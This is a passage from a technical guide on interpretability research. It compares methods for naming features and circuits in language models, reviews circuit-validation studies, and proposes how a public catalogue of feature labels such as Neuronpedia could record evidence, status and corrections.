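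A cataloguer should therefore store "say Austin" as the name of a group in one graph, along with the prompt and the group's members. Copying that name into each feature's general entry would make many of those entries too narrow.

### Choosing a method

| | ADAG | Grouping by description | Probe prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for grouping | causes and effects over many prompts | written descriptions | responses to four or five probes |
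| How to check one assignment | compare the neurons' profiles | read the descriptions and judge | find the rule and threshold that decided it |
| Cost | up to thousands of descriptions per set of prompts | about $0.05 to $0.60 per graph | 14 to 24 minutes on one GPU per graph |
| What people choose | the number of groups | the instructions | the thresholds and the list of function words |
| What the grouping ignores | behaviour outside the set of prompts | layer, position and links | links, and behaviour outside the probes |

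Probe prompting is the easiest to audit because anyone can trace a name to a number and dispute it. But its rules are brittle. They depend on a list of 87 English function words, and they gave incoherent results on a French prompt until the researchers added French words. The rule for say-X features also assumes these features don't occur before layer 7, which may not hold in another model.

Grouping by description takes the least work to produce a first draft of many graphs, but a reader who disagrees with a group has no rule to inspect. The work ADAG requires depends on how many descriptions it tries. With 64 groups, two descriptions per group and 20 attempts at each, it would have to write and score 2,560 descriptions. These cover the whole set of prompts, so ADAG is better suited to studying one behaviour in many variants, such as the jailbreak, than to studying a single graph.

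The published scores can't show which method groups best, because ADAG used neurons from Llama, the other two used different dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, and each study had its own tests. The swap test could compare the methods, because it needs only lists of features and their names. Running all three methods on the same Dallas graph, with one fixed setting for each, would be a reasonable start.

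All three methods also start from graphs with fixed attention patterns, so none of them could have found the S-inhibition heads, whose only role is to change where other heads attend.

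## Checking a named circuit and recognising it elsewhere

Once the parts of a circuit have names, people start to call the whole thing "the circuit for X". That phrase makes four claims:

- The circuit suffices for X, so the model can still do X when everything else is disabled.
- Little of the circuit is spare.
- The circuit is specific to X, so ablating it harms X more than it harms other tasks.
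- It is the only set of parts that does the job, or at least the main one.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild*, which described the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John, introduced three criteria that cover the first two claims. In the simplified versions below, M is the model, C is the circuit, and s is the score on the task, such as the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Averages are over test prompts.

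faithfulness gap = average of |s(M) − s(C)|

leftover score = average of s(M without C)

effect of part e = average of |s(C) − s(C without e)|

A circuit is faithful if its score on the task is close to the full model's. It is complete if the rest of the model scores no better than chance without it. It is minimal if removing any part noticeably changes the circuit's score.

Suppose a model has four heads. It gets 4 points if at least one of heads 1 and 2 is working, and 1 more if head 3 is working. Head 4 does nothing.

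| Circuit | Faithfulness gap | Leftover score | Smallest effect of any part |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads 1 and 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| heads 2 and 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| heads 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| head 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

No circuit passes all three tests. The top two are incomplete because the head each one leaves out takes over, and the third appears to include unnecessary heads because removing head 1 or head 2 alone changes nothing. One remedy is to test each part after removing some of the others. With head 2 gone, removing head 1 lowers performance by 4 points, while removing head 4 never lowers it. But the number of combinations doubles with every part, so a large circuit has too many to test them all.

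The scores also depend on what replaces the disabled parts. Some researchers use zeros, and others use activations from a similar prompt that lacks the key information. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, give the example of changing 1973 to 1901 in "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19". Activations from the altered prompt still carry whatever the two prompts have in common, so a circuit can pass while relying on information from parts of the model outside it.

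An entry that lists only a circuit's heads doesn't specify what was tested, because the result also depends on which connections are kept. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared keeping only a circuit's own connections with keeping every outgoing connection from its components. Keeping every outgoing connection raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

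### How known circuits score

Shi and colleagues turned the criteria into statistical tests. The first checks whether the circuit and the model are equally likely to outperform each other on a prompt. The second checks whether the model's performance is unrelated to that of the parts outside the circuit. The third adds random paths to the circuit and checks whether each original link matters more than the added paths.

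| Circuit | Matches the model | Nothing relevant left over | No spare links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built by hand | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, in a small model | fail | pass | pass |
| Variable names in Python documentation, in a small model | fail | fail | pass |
| Mary and John, in GPT-2 Small | fail | fail | fail |
| Later years ("greater than"), in GPT-2 Small | fail | fail | fail |

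The researchers could remove about half the links from the greater-than circuit, and about 20% from the Mary and John circuit, without making either less faithful. Yet both circuits were more faithful than random ones containing 90% of the model's links, so they clearly aren't arbitrary. A pass in either of the first two columns is weaker evidence than it looks. It means only that the test detected no problem, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the test would miss one.

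For naming, these results favour "a circuit for X" over "the circuit for X", with the scores next to the name.

### Parts that every task uses

A circuit can pass all these tests and still not be specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest estimated importance. They defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of the examples.

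They measured consistency as the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. They measured specificity as the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit, minus the average loss when they ablate the other five. The two estimation methods were EAP-IG and RelP.

| Units | Method | Consistency (median) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
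| | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

When circuits were made of heads and blocks, ablating another task's circuit reduced performance on a task nearly as much as ablating its own. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their task but changed from one example to the next. Circuits made of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like the neuron circuits, though Li and Subramani call this result preliminary.

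The overlap is partly due to the size of the units. Gemma-2-2B has 234 attention heads and MLP blocks, so an example's circuit has about 23 of them. Under EAP-IG, more than 90% of the circuit components in the two Gemma models were MLP blocks. Gemma-2-2B has only 26 of these blocks, so two such circuits are almost certain to share most of their parts. Overlap depended more on the method than on the task. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 (shared units divided by all units in either circuit), while the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

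The sharing may still be real, since a model could well use the same general-purpose components for many tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. A catalogue shouldn't name such components after addition just because an addition study found them. Ablating the components specific to addition removed 95% of accuracy on addition but 25% on the other tasks, so the name "addition circuit" fits them much better.

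### Different circuits for one behaviour

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) challenge the claim that a behaviour has only one circuit. They searched GPT-2 for circuits that work with everything else set to zero, and penalised each search for reusing links from earlier results. On the Mary and John task, two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 links both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time, but shared only 96 links. Of 7,382 links, 11 were common to all 20 circuits. The researchers conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid ways to produce the behaviour, and that no small set of parts is essential.

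Their results clearly show that a search can return very different sets of links, but are weaker evidence that GPT-2 contains many independent mechanisms. If the two circuits worked independently, the larger one should still work after the smaller one is removed. The remaining network still has 1,193 of the larger circuit's 1,289 links, but its accuracy is 46%, about the same as guessing. Either the shared links are crucial, or the rest of the network interferes.

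The 11 common links also scored over 90% by themselves, which looks like a shared core. Chen and colleagues reduced this core to three links that scored 86.7%. Removing any one of the three from the full model did almost no harm, but removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31%. When they banned all three, the search failed on the full task and succeeded only on each of the task's two sentence patterns separately. The right name always comes first in one pattern and second in the other, so a circuit could succeed on either pattern alone by relying on position, without detecting which name occurs twice.

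The number of alternative circuits also depends on how strictly researchers define the behaviour. With another search method, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 6.4% when they only had to produce the right answer, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

Bayat Makou and colleagues offer a different explanation for such variety. They studied a copying task, in which a model reads "A B C D", then some other words, then "A B C", and should continue with "D". They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using words from different frequency bands. In the largest model, circuits for different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, close to the 0.39 from repeated searches within one band. The low overlap between bands therefore doesn't show that rare and common words need different mechanisms. Links found for a single band helped the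 other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own band. In all but the smallest model, the links shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

So the circuits differed mainly because the search was noisy, and the mechanism appeared to be the same. As a check, the researchers trained small models to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference. They didn't test whether the mechanism varies between token positions or between features inside a component.

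The opposite mistake is to merge different mechanisms under one name. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for 32 variants of four tasks. Only 43 of 136 pairs of variants had circuits that each also worked on the other variant's prompts.

### Behaviours, mechanisms and sets of components

A catalogue can handle both problems by keeping three linked kinds of entry:

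- A behaviour entry states what the model does, such as "completes the sentence with the name that occurs only once".
- A mechanism entry describes how, as a sequence of roles: detect the repeated name, keep attention away from it, output the other name.
- A component-set entry lists the units and links that one search returned, with the model, method, prompts and scores.

The mechanism should carry the circuit's name, because a behaviour can have several mechanisms and a mechanism can have many component sets.

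To decide whether two component sets belong to the same mechanism, a cataloguer can start by testing each on the other's prompts. If neither works, they probably need separate mechanism entries. If only one works, it may simply be the larger set. In the biggest Pythia model, for example, circuits for rarer words had more links and scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits for common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones.

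If both work, the roles still need checking, since two different mechanisms could each handle every prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked the roles by swapping internal activations between runs on rare and common words, and found the activations interchangeable.

### Universality

Reusing a circuit's name in another model assumes some degree of universality, the hypothesis that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues proposed this hypothesis in *Zoom In*. If it is mostly false, researchers will have to concentrate on a few important models.

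Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the hypothesis is unclear until we specify what counts as the same circuit. Two circuits could count as the same because they do the same job, form at the same point in training, occupy similar layers, connect to other parts in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of weight space.

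Trott tested timing and position on previous-token heads, using nine training runs for each of four Pythia sizes. For each head, he measured

R = average over tokens i of A(i, i − 1)

where A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that token i gives to the token before it. In nearly every run, the highest R began to rise after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The heads' positions varied much more. In the smallest model, they usually formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study doesn't show that they have the same effect on the output.

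An address such as "layer 3, head 1" has no special meaning in another training run, even one with the same architecture and data. A description of the head's role is more likely to carry over.

### Triangulation across languages

Mechanisms can also recur across languages within a model. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024), Bayat Makou and colleagues compare how Gemma makes verbs agree with their subjects in English and Spanish. They report consistent circuits, including a direction for singular and plural that doesn't depend on the language. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues isolated mechanisms for three grammatical constructions within single languages and found that the mechanisms transferred to other languages in all four models tested.

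*Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Long, 2025) proposes accepting a circuit only if it recurs in this way. The test uses a "reference family", a set of variants of a prompt that change its surface form but preserve its meaning. Ablating the circuit must harm the behaviour, the circuit must be sufficient for the behaviour, and both results must hold across the family. A related abstract, *Towards Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, requires interventions to have large enough effects in the same direction across the variants.

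Suppose ablating an agreement circuit lowers the score by 2.1 in English, 1.8 in Spanish and 0.1 in Turkish. If the rule requires a drop of at least 0.5 in each language, the circuit fails, even though the average drop of 1.3 looks convincing. This is a good reason to reject the name "subject–verb agreement circuit", but the same components may still deserve an entry as "agreement in English and Spanish". After a failed test, a cataloguer should usually narrow the name rather than delete the entry. The same rule could be applied to a family of models, as long as somebody decides which models belong to the family before seeing the results.

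### Reusing the name "induction head"

Induction heads are the best test of whether a name used in one model can be applied in another, because researchers have studied them in so many models. The table applies Trott's five kinds of correspondence to them.

| Correspondence | Evidence for induction heads | Needed to reuse the name? |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Heads that match repeated text and copy what followed occur in models of many sizes | yes |
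| Connections | They use information from previous-token heads | only for "induction circuit" |
| Timing | They follow similar courses during training | no, but it adds confidence |
| Position | They tend to occur at similar relative depths | no |
| Region of weight space | Trott cites none | no |

Trott defines an induction head partly by its connection to a previous-token head. But *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defined these heads by their behaviour, so a head that finds the earlier text by another route would still qualify. Calling something an "induction circuit" is a stronger claim, because it implies the connection and so needs evidence of it. Bayat Makou and colleagues found such evidence in all five Pythia models, where 85% to 100% of this two-step mechanism was common to every frequency band.

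Attention patterns alone can't establish what a head does, so a cataloguer should also ablate the head in the new model. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that accuracy is a poor measure near its floor or ceiling, so the test should use prompts that the model often, but not always, copies correctly. The cataloguer should also ablate comparable heads as controls.

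A successful ablation doesn't show what the head contributes. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) recommends moving a head's activation from one prompt to a matched prompt that requires a different operation. If the head carries out the operation it is named for, the model's answer should shift towards the first prompt's operation more than it does in control swaps. According to the paper's title, heads can pass the easier tests and fail this one.

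*Verdict Tier 4*, on the website Mechanistic Validity, ranks induction heads as the strongest candidate for a claim supported by several independent kinds of evidence: attention patterns, how heads combine, changes during training, searches across models, and ablation. It does not count two versions of the same patching method as independent, because both rely on the same assumptions.

### Naming recurring shapes

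Some circuits have the same pattern of connections but do different things. Biologists call such a pattern a network motif if it occurs more often than expected by chance. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025), a review of networks in biology, notes that motifs first found in the gene regulation of the bacterium *E. coli* also occur in yeast, plants and humans.

One well-known motif is the feed-forward loop, in which X affects Z both directly and through Y. A cataloguer could count such loops in an attribution graph and compare the number with counts from randomly rewired graphs:

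z = (actual count − average random count) / standard deviation of the random counts

If the graph has 30 loops and the random graphs average 12 with a standard deviation of 4, then z is 4.5, so random rewiring would be unlikely to produce that many loops.

The choice of random graphs is particularly important for transformers. Information can pass from any layer to all later ones but never back, so feed-forward loops form easily and cycles are impossible within one pass. The random graphs should keep each unit in its layer and preserve its number of incoming and outgoing links. Otherwise, a high count of feed-forward loops may reflect only the architecture.

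"Feed-forward loop" describes a circuit's shape but not its function, so it works better as a searchable tag than as a name. A search for the tag could show that a circuit for arithmetic and one for grammar have the same layout, but only interventions could show whether the intermediate component, Y, plays the same role in both.

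## Building and maintaining the catalogue

Other people can use names, scores and intervention results only if someone keeps them in one place and corrects them. Several public collections provide part of this, but none stores everything a reader needs to judge a label.

### Images, datasets and a game

OpenAI opened one of the earliest collections, OpenAI Microscope, in 2020. It gave each neuron in several well-known vision models a web page showing images optimised to activate the neuron and photographs that activated it strongly. Two people who disagreed about a neuron could look at the same evidence. But Microscope had no written descriptions to score or correct, so each visitor had to interpret the images themselves.

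Released datasets contain descriptions. Bills and colleagues, for example, published GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons, with a score for each description. A fixed dataset makes an analysis easy to repeat, but a wrong description stays in every copy.

Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. Its founder, Lin (2025), recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the project asked the public to describe neurons in an early experiment. This experiment grew into a role-playing game with pixel art, collectibles, leaderboards and an item shop. Language models scored the players' descriptions, and Lin hoped to use the results to train models to explain neurons accurately.

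Players submitted over 10,000 descriptions, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. This is a good result for volunteers, although this type of score can favour a broad description over a precise one. Since the other half scored no higher than GPT-4's, a catalogue would have gained most by keeping both descriptions of each neuron and testing them against each other. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons, so 10,000 descriptions could cover only 27% of them at most.

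Lin gives a different reason for dropping the game: it served only one part of one research question. In early 2024, under Joseph Bloom's direction, Neuronpedia closed the game and became a platform where researchers could search, test and steer features through a web page or a program. In March 2025, Lin released the code and over four terabytes of data covering 11 models, with more than 60 million features and other vectors, 50 million descriptions and 3 billion activations. If these round figures are roughly right, about 10 million vectors had no description, or more if some vectors had more than one. By October 2026, Neuronpedia's home page listed 40 models.

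Neuronpedia's entry for feature 74028 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B's cross-layer transcoder is typical. It gives the feature's description as "the" and names the explainer (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and the method. It also lists the text collection, the share of tokens on which the feature is active, and the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses most. The field for scores is empty, and the entry doesn't include a date for the description, an intervention result or any sign of whether somebody has checked the label.

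A check would be worthwhile here. The ten tokens the feature suppresses most are all forms of "low" or "least", and it lowers their scores by at least twice as much as it raises the score of any other token. Someone searching for features that affect "low" would not find this one by its description.

### Catalogues of weights, circuits and papers

Weightpedia describes individual weights, mainly in OpenAI's sparse Python model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) explain the method in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set a weight to zero, run the model on a body of text and find the tokens where its predictions change most. A language model reads these tokens, with eight tokens of context on each side, and writes 100 candidate descriptions as short Python functions. Each function returns "true" wherever the weight should matter. For example,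 one function might return "true" for numbers such as "200" and "201", and another for a word directly after a quotation mark.

To score a function, the researchers disable the weight everywhere, then restore it only where the function returns "true":

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss with the weight disabled − normal loss)

They calculate a second value, the inverse, in the same way but restore the weight only where the function returns "false". The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. A function passes if it scores at least 0.75 and returns "true" on no more than half of the tokens.

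Suppose disabling a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.002, for a recovery of 0.8. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, for an inverse of 0.1. The score is 0.8, and the function passes. A function that was always true would score 1, so the test limits how often a function may be true.

The researchers then tested the best function for each weight on text that the language model had not seen. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed:

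| Model | Text used to write the function | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

In the last column, a weight passes only if its average score over the ten samples is reliably high. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for the sparse models, higher than their results on this strictest test. Choosing the best of 100 functions on one text makes a high score by luck more likely, and weights with tiny effects can also score well by accident. The drop for Pythia, from 12.0% to 0.4%, is a strong reason for any catalogue to store a score from new text.

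Weightpedia's descriptions are unusually easy to check because they are functions that anyone can rerun on more text without needing a language model to interpret them. However, they only describe when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases.

The *Zoo of Known Circuits*, a chapter of an online guide, is an informal list of circuits. A new entry needs a clear description of the behaviour, a list of the components involved, causal evidence and reproducible code. The guide also encourages contributors to verify a circuit in several ways and test it in other models.

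These requirements are sensible, but they don't help much unless somebody also applies them to the existing entries, some of which don't meet them. The entry for the circuit behind the Mary and John sentence counts 26 attention heads in seven groups, but names only five of the groups and gives no head numbers. Another entry places GPT-2 Small's induction heads in layers 1 and 2, although the ones in *Interpretability in the Wild* are in layers 5 and 6.

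Lin and colleagues describe Neuronpedia's Interpretability Explorer, launched in April 2026, as a crowdsourced map of papers, tools, replications and other resources, grouped by topic. Users can't look up individual features in it, but it could still support a catalogue of features. Neuronpedia plans to list replications made with a community tool that reruns published experiments on other models. A catalogue entry could then link to a replication of the experiment that supports its label.

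### The record, field by field

The table shows a fuller record. "In use" means Neuronpedia's entries already have the field, and "proposed" means they don't display it.

| Field | What can go wrong without it | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Two features with the same name look like one | in use |
| Model version and dictionary release | A result from one version of a model passes for a result from another | in use |
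| Corpus | "Never active" looks like a permanent property of the feature | in use |
| Kind tags, each with its test | A search for output features misses most of them | proposed, though the promoted tokens and activation frequency are in use |
| Descriptions, each with a date, an author or explainer, and a prompt | Nobody can tell why two descriptions differ, or which is newer | method and explainer in use, date and prompt version proposed |
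| Scores, with the inactive texts used | A score against random texts looks as good as one against similar texts | scores in use, details of the inactive texts proposed |
| Intervention results | Readers take "say X" for a tested effect | proposed, though the site has a steering tool |
| Links to related units and circuits | A general feature with holes looks complete | similar features and user-made lists in use, the type of link proposed |
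| Status | A first draft looks as reliable as a tested description | proposed |

The model field needs an exact identifier because display names can be wrong. Neuronpedia's home page shows two models as "Gemma-4-E2B", but their identifiers are gemma-4-e2b and gemma-4-e4b.

The corpus field should give the number of tokens in the corpus as well as its title. For the features in this transcoder, Neuronpedia used 16,384 passages of 128 tokens from the Pile, or about 2.1 million tokens. It displays the share of active tokens to three decimal places, so a feature with ten active tokens appears as "0.000%". A raw count would distinguish that feature from one with no active tokens.

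A raw count also helps people who download entries avoid mistaking active features for dead ones. One saved copy of Neuronpedia's entry for feature 91596 at layer 0 shows the message "No Known Activations" beside a frequency of 0.154%, or about 3,200 active tokens. The examples probably load separately, but a program that collected only the message would record the feature as dead.

A description should include the version of the method used to write it, because software doesn't always follow its published rules. In *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi (2025) says that a feature most active on "of" should be named after a word before "of", such as "capital" in "capital of Texas". The paper notes that the code searched the text after "of" instead, so names written before and after the fix could differ even though the method's name was the same.

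It also helps to distinguish an empty field from a negative finding. A field should be blank only if nobody has entered anything, and "None found" should be used only if somebody looked, with a note of where. Neuronpedia's entry for feature 74105 displays "No Explanations Found", so a reader can't tell whether an attempt to explain the feature failed or none was made.

### Evidence codes from biology

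Biologists have maintained a catalogue with a similar problem for more than two decades. The Gene Ontology is a shared vocabulary for what genes do, and databases use it to annotate genes in many species. An annotation links a gene's product to a term from the vocabulary, cites a source and adds an evidence code, a short tag for the kind of evidence. Several of the codes have a fairly close counterpart for features:

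| Code | Meaning in the Gene Ontology | Counterpart for a feature |
|---|---|---|
| IDA | Inferred from Direct Assay | Somebody measured activations on new texts chosen to test the description |
| IMP | Inferred from Mutant Phenotype | Somebody ablated or steered the feature |
| IGI | Inferred from Genetic Interaction | Somebody changed several features together |
| ISS | Inferred from Sequence or Structural Similarity | Somebody copied the description from a similar feature |
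| IEA | Inferred from Electronic Annotation | A program wrote the description and nobody reviewed it |
| ND | No biological Data available | Somebody looked for a description and found none that worked |

The codes describe the kind of evidence but don't rank its quality. A careless ablation gets the same code as a careful one, so a feature's entry would need both the code and the result. The Gene Ontology also lets curators add the qualifier NOT to record that a gene product lacks a particular function. A catalogue of features could do the same for results such as "not active in most lies tested", so that other researchers don't try the same "deception" feature as a lie detector.

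This comparison has the same limits as the one with species, because features have no common descent and can depend on the random seed used to train a dictionary. This especially weakens the similarity code, which works partly because related species inherited similar genes.

Features also lack a shared vocabulary like the Gene Ontology's. Two laboratories that choose the same Gene Ontology term are making the same claim, but the feature labels "Texas" and "places in Texas" might mean the same thing or different things. Cataloguers could start with a short list of standard terms for common roles, such as "promotes a token", and leave the rest as free text.

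For an open model, a feature catalogue entry could store an ablation as a short program, including the prompts, strength and controls, so that a reader who doubted the result could rerun the test. Gene annotations have to refer readers to a paper instead, because repeating an experiment on a gene can take months.

### A record for feature 74108

The table applies this scheme to feature 74108, which probe prompting named "say capital" after its responses to a few test prompts.

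| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Identifier | gemma-2-2b/20-clt-hp/74108 |
| Model version | Gemma-2-2B, or possibly its instruction-tuned version |
| Dictionary | cross-layer transcoder, layer 20, from the Circuit Tracer release of August 2025 |
| Corpus | for the name, the Dallas prompt and a few probe prompts; for ordinary text, blank |
| Kind tags | output feature, by the probe-prompting rules; other tags blank |
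| Highest activation on the probes | 63.31, on "the" just before "capital" |
| First description | "say capital", from rules applied to the probes, 2025; code version blank |
| Second description | "say a capital", a proposed alternative, untested |
| Scores | blank |
| Interventions on this feature | blank |
| Links | the "say capital" groups in the Dallas and Oakland graphs |
| Evidence | a program's output (IEA) |
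| Status | machine-described |

The uncertainty about the model comes from Birardi's paper, which names Gemma-2-2B in some places and Gemma-2-2B-it in others. The instruction-tuned version, Gemma-2-2B-it, has different weights, so its activations could differ from those of the model in the identifier. Neuronpedia's entries for features 74028 and 74105 list the Pile as their corpus. The entry for 74108 probably uses it too, but a cataloguer should check before filling in the blank.

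The swap tests that Birardi and Paulo ran changed groups of features, so the results belong in the records of those groups. Copying the success rate into the record for feature 74108 would credit it with an effect that other features may have produced. The feature's high activation doesn't show that it influenced the answer either, because activation strength had almost no correlation with influence on the answer (0.02) among the features Birardi examined.

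One test could fill the intervention field and help choose between the two descriptions. If ablating 74108 lowers the score of "capital" after "a state is the" but leaves the score of "Austin" unchanged after "The capital city of Texas is", the narrower description fits better. If it lowers both scores, "say a capital" fits better. The status could change only after the test was run on new prompts of both kinds and with a set of control features.

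### Status levels

Status should apply to each description separately, because one feature can have a sound description of its input and a false one of its output. Five levels are probably enough:

| Status | Condition |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled | The unit has no description, though it may have examples and promoted tokens |
| Machine-described | A program wrote the description, and it hasn't passed a test on new material |
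| Tested | The description passed a stated test on texts or prompts that nobody used to write it |
| Disputed | Two descriptions conflict, or a test gave an unclear result |
| Withdrawn | The description clearly failed, and stays visible with the date and the reason |

An untested description written by a person can have the same rank as a machine-written one, with the person listed as its author. The label "tested" should always include the claim that was tested, as in "tested, input" or "tested, effect". Otherwise, readers could mistake a good detection score for proof that a feature described as "say capital" has that effect.

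A single bad result shouldn't be enough to withdraw a description, because scores vary with the sample of text. The ten-sample test from Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggests a rule. Suppose the pass mark is 0.75 and the range of doubt extends two standard errors on either side of the average score. An average of 0.85 with a standard error of 0.03 passes, because the bottom of its range is 0.79. An average of 0.72 with the same error has a range of 0.66 to 0.78, which includes the pass mark, so the description becomes disputed. An average of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.05 has a range entirely below the pass mark, so the cataloguer can withdraw the description.

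### When a test contradicts a label

Feature 12928, at layer 1 of the same transcoder, has two conflicting labels. One, written by a machine, is "AssemblyCulture", a term from program code. The other, produced by probe prompting, is "(texas) related". Birardi then looked up the feature's strongest example on Neuronpedia and found a Texas government document containing both "Texas" and "Austin".

This document only weakly supports the new name, because a feature for government documents would also respond to it. The old label might also be a token that the feature promotes, in which case it describes the output and doesn't conflict with the new name.

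A cataloguer would first store both labels, mark them as disputed and add "government documents" as a third candidate. The next step is to write texts on which the candidates disagree. If all three describe the input, they predict:

| Text | "AssemblyCulture" | "Texas" | "Government documents" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe for Texas chili | inactive | active | inactive |
| Minutes of a council meeting in Ohio | inactive | inactive | active |
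| Program code containing "AssemblyCulture" | active | inactive | inactive |

The test would need several texts of each kind, since a single recipe could contain something else that activates the feature. If the feature responds to the recipes and not to the other texts, the cataloguer marks the label "Texas" as "tested, input" and then checks whether the feature promotes "AssemblyCulture". If it does, the cataloguer moves the old label to the output side as a draft. If it doesn't, the cataloguer marks the old label "withdrawn" and links to the test. If the feature responds to none of the texts, the right description may be "Texas government documents", which would need its own test.

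The cataloguer also has to review everything that relied on the old label. Any feature in another dictionary that received its description by copying should return to "disputed", and the cataloguer should recheck any circuit whose name depends on the label. This is possible only if the link field records where each copied description came from. The old label should stay in the catalogue with a withdrawal notice, because people will still see it in papers and search for it.

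### When somebody replaces a model or dictionary

Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b* page lists four collections of features, dated July 2024, April 2025, August 2025 and October 2025. None of the newer collections replaced an older one. This is the right policy because papers cite the old features, and reusing an identifier for a different feature would make those papers wrong.

When a new dictionary arrives, a cataloguer can proceed as follows:

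1. Give every new feature a new identifier, and add a note to the old dictionary that a newer one exists.
2. Calculate cross-links between the two, with the measure and the direction of each link.
3. Copy descriptions across the strongest links as drafts, with similarity as the evidence and "machine-described" as the status.
4. Leave the scores and intervention results with the old features, and test the drafts again.

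Retraining a dictionary with only a different random seed can leave many tested descriptions without a matching feature. If the old dictionary has 1,000 tested descriptions and features match at the 42% rate that Paulo and Belrose found in Pythia, about 420 descriptions can be transferred to the new one. The other 580 remain correct, but only for the old dictionary. Common features recur more often than rare ones, so more descriptions would transfer if most of them were for common features.

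A new version of the model needs the same treatment, even if its features look familiar. Lin and colleagues mention a community tool, NP-Feature-Compare, that puts two entries side by side, such as a feature from Gemma 3 4B and one from its instruction-tuned version. This makes it easier to find entries that might be linked, but similar examples don't show that the features have similar effects. For an unrelated model, a cataloguer can usually reuse only the description of a role or mechanism, and has to look for the parts again.

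Copies of the catalogue are harder to correct than the original. Lin released Neuronpedia's code, so anyone can run a private version and import the public data, and a description withdrawn from the main site can remain in these copies. Copies are still useful as backups. DeLeeuw and colleagues, for example, lost some of the records from their deception study when a hosting platform closed. Each public export should have a version number, a date and a list of changed or withdrawn descriptions, so that people who run copies can apply the corrections.

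Published figures don't update when a label changes, but researchers can print the identifier and the export version next to each name. A reader who sees "say capital" in an old figure can then check whether the label is still current.
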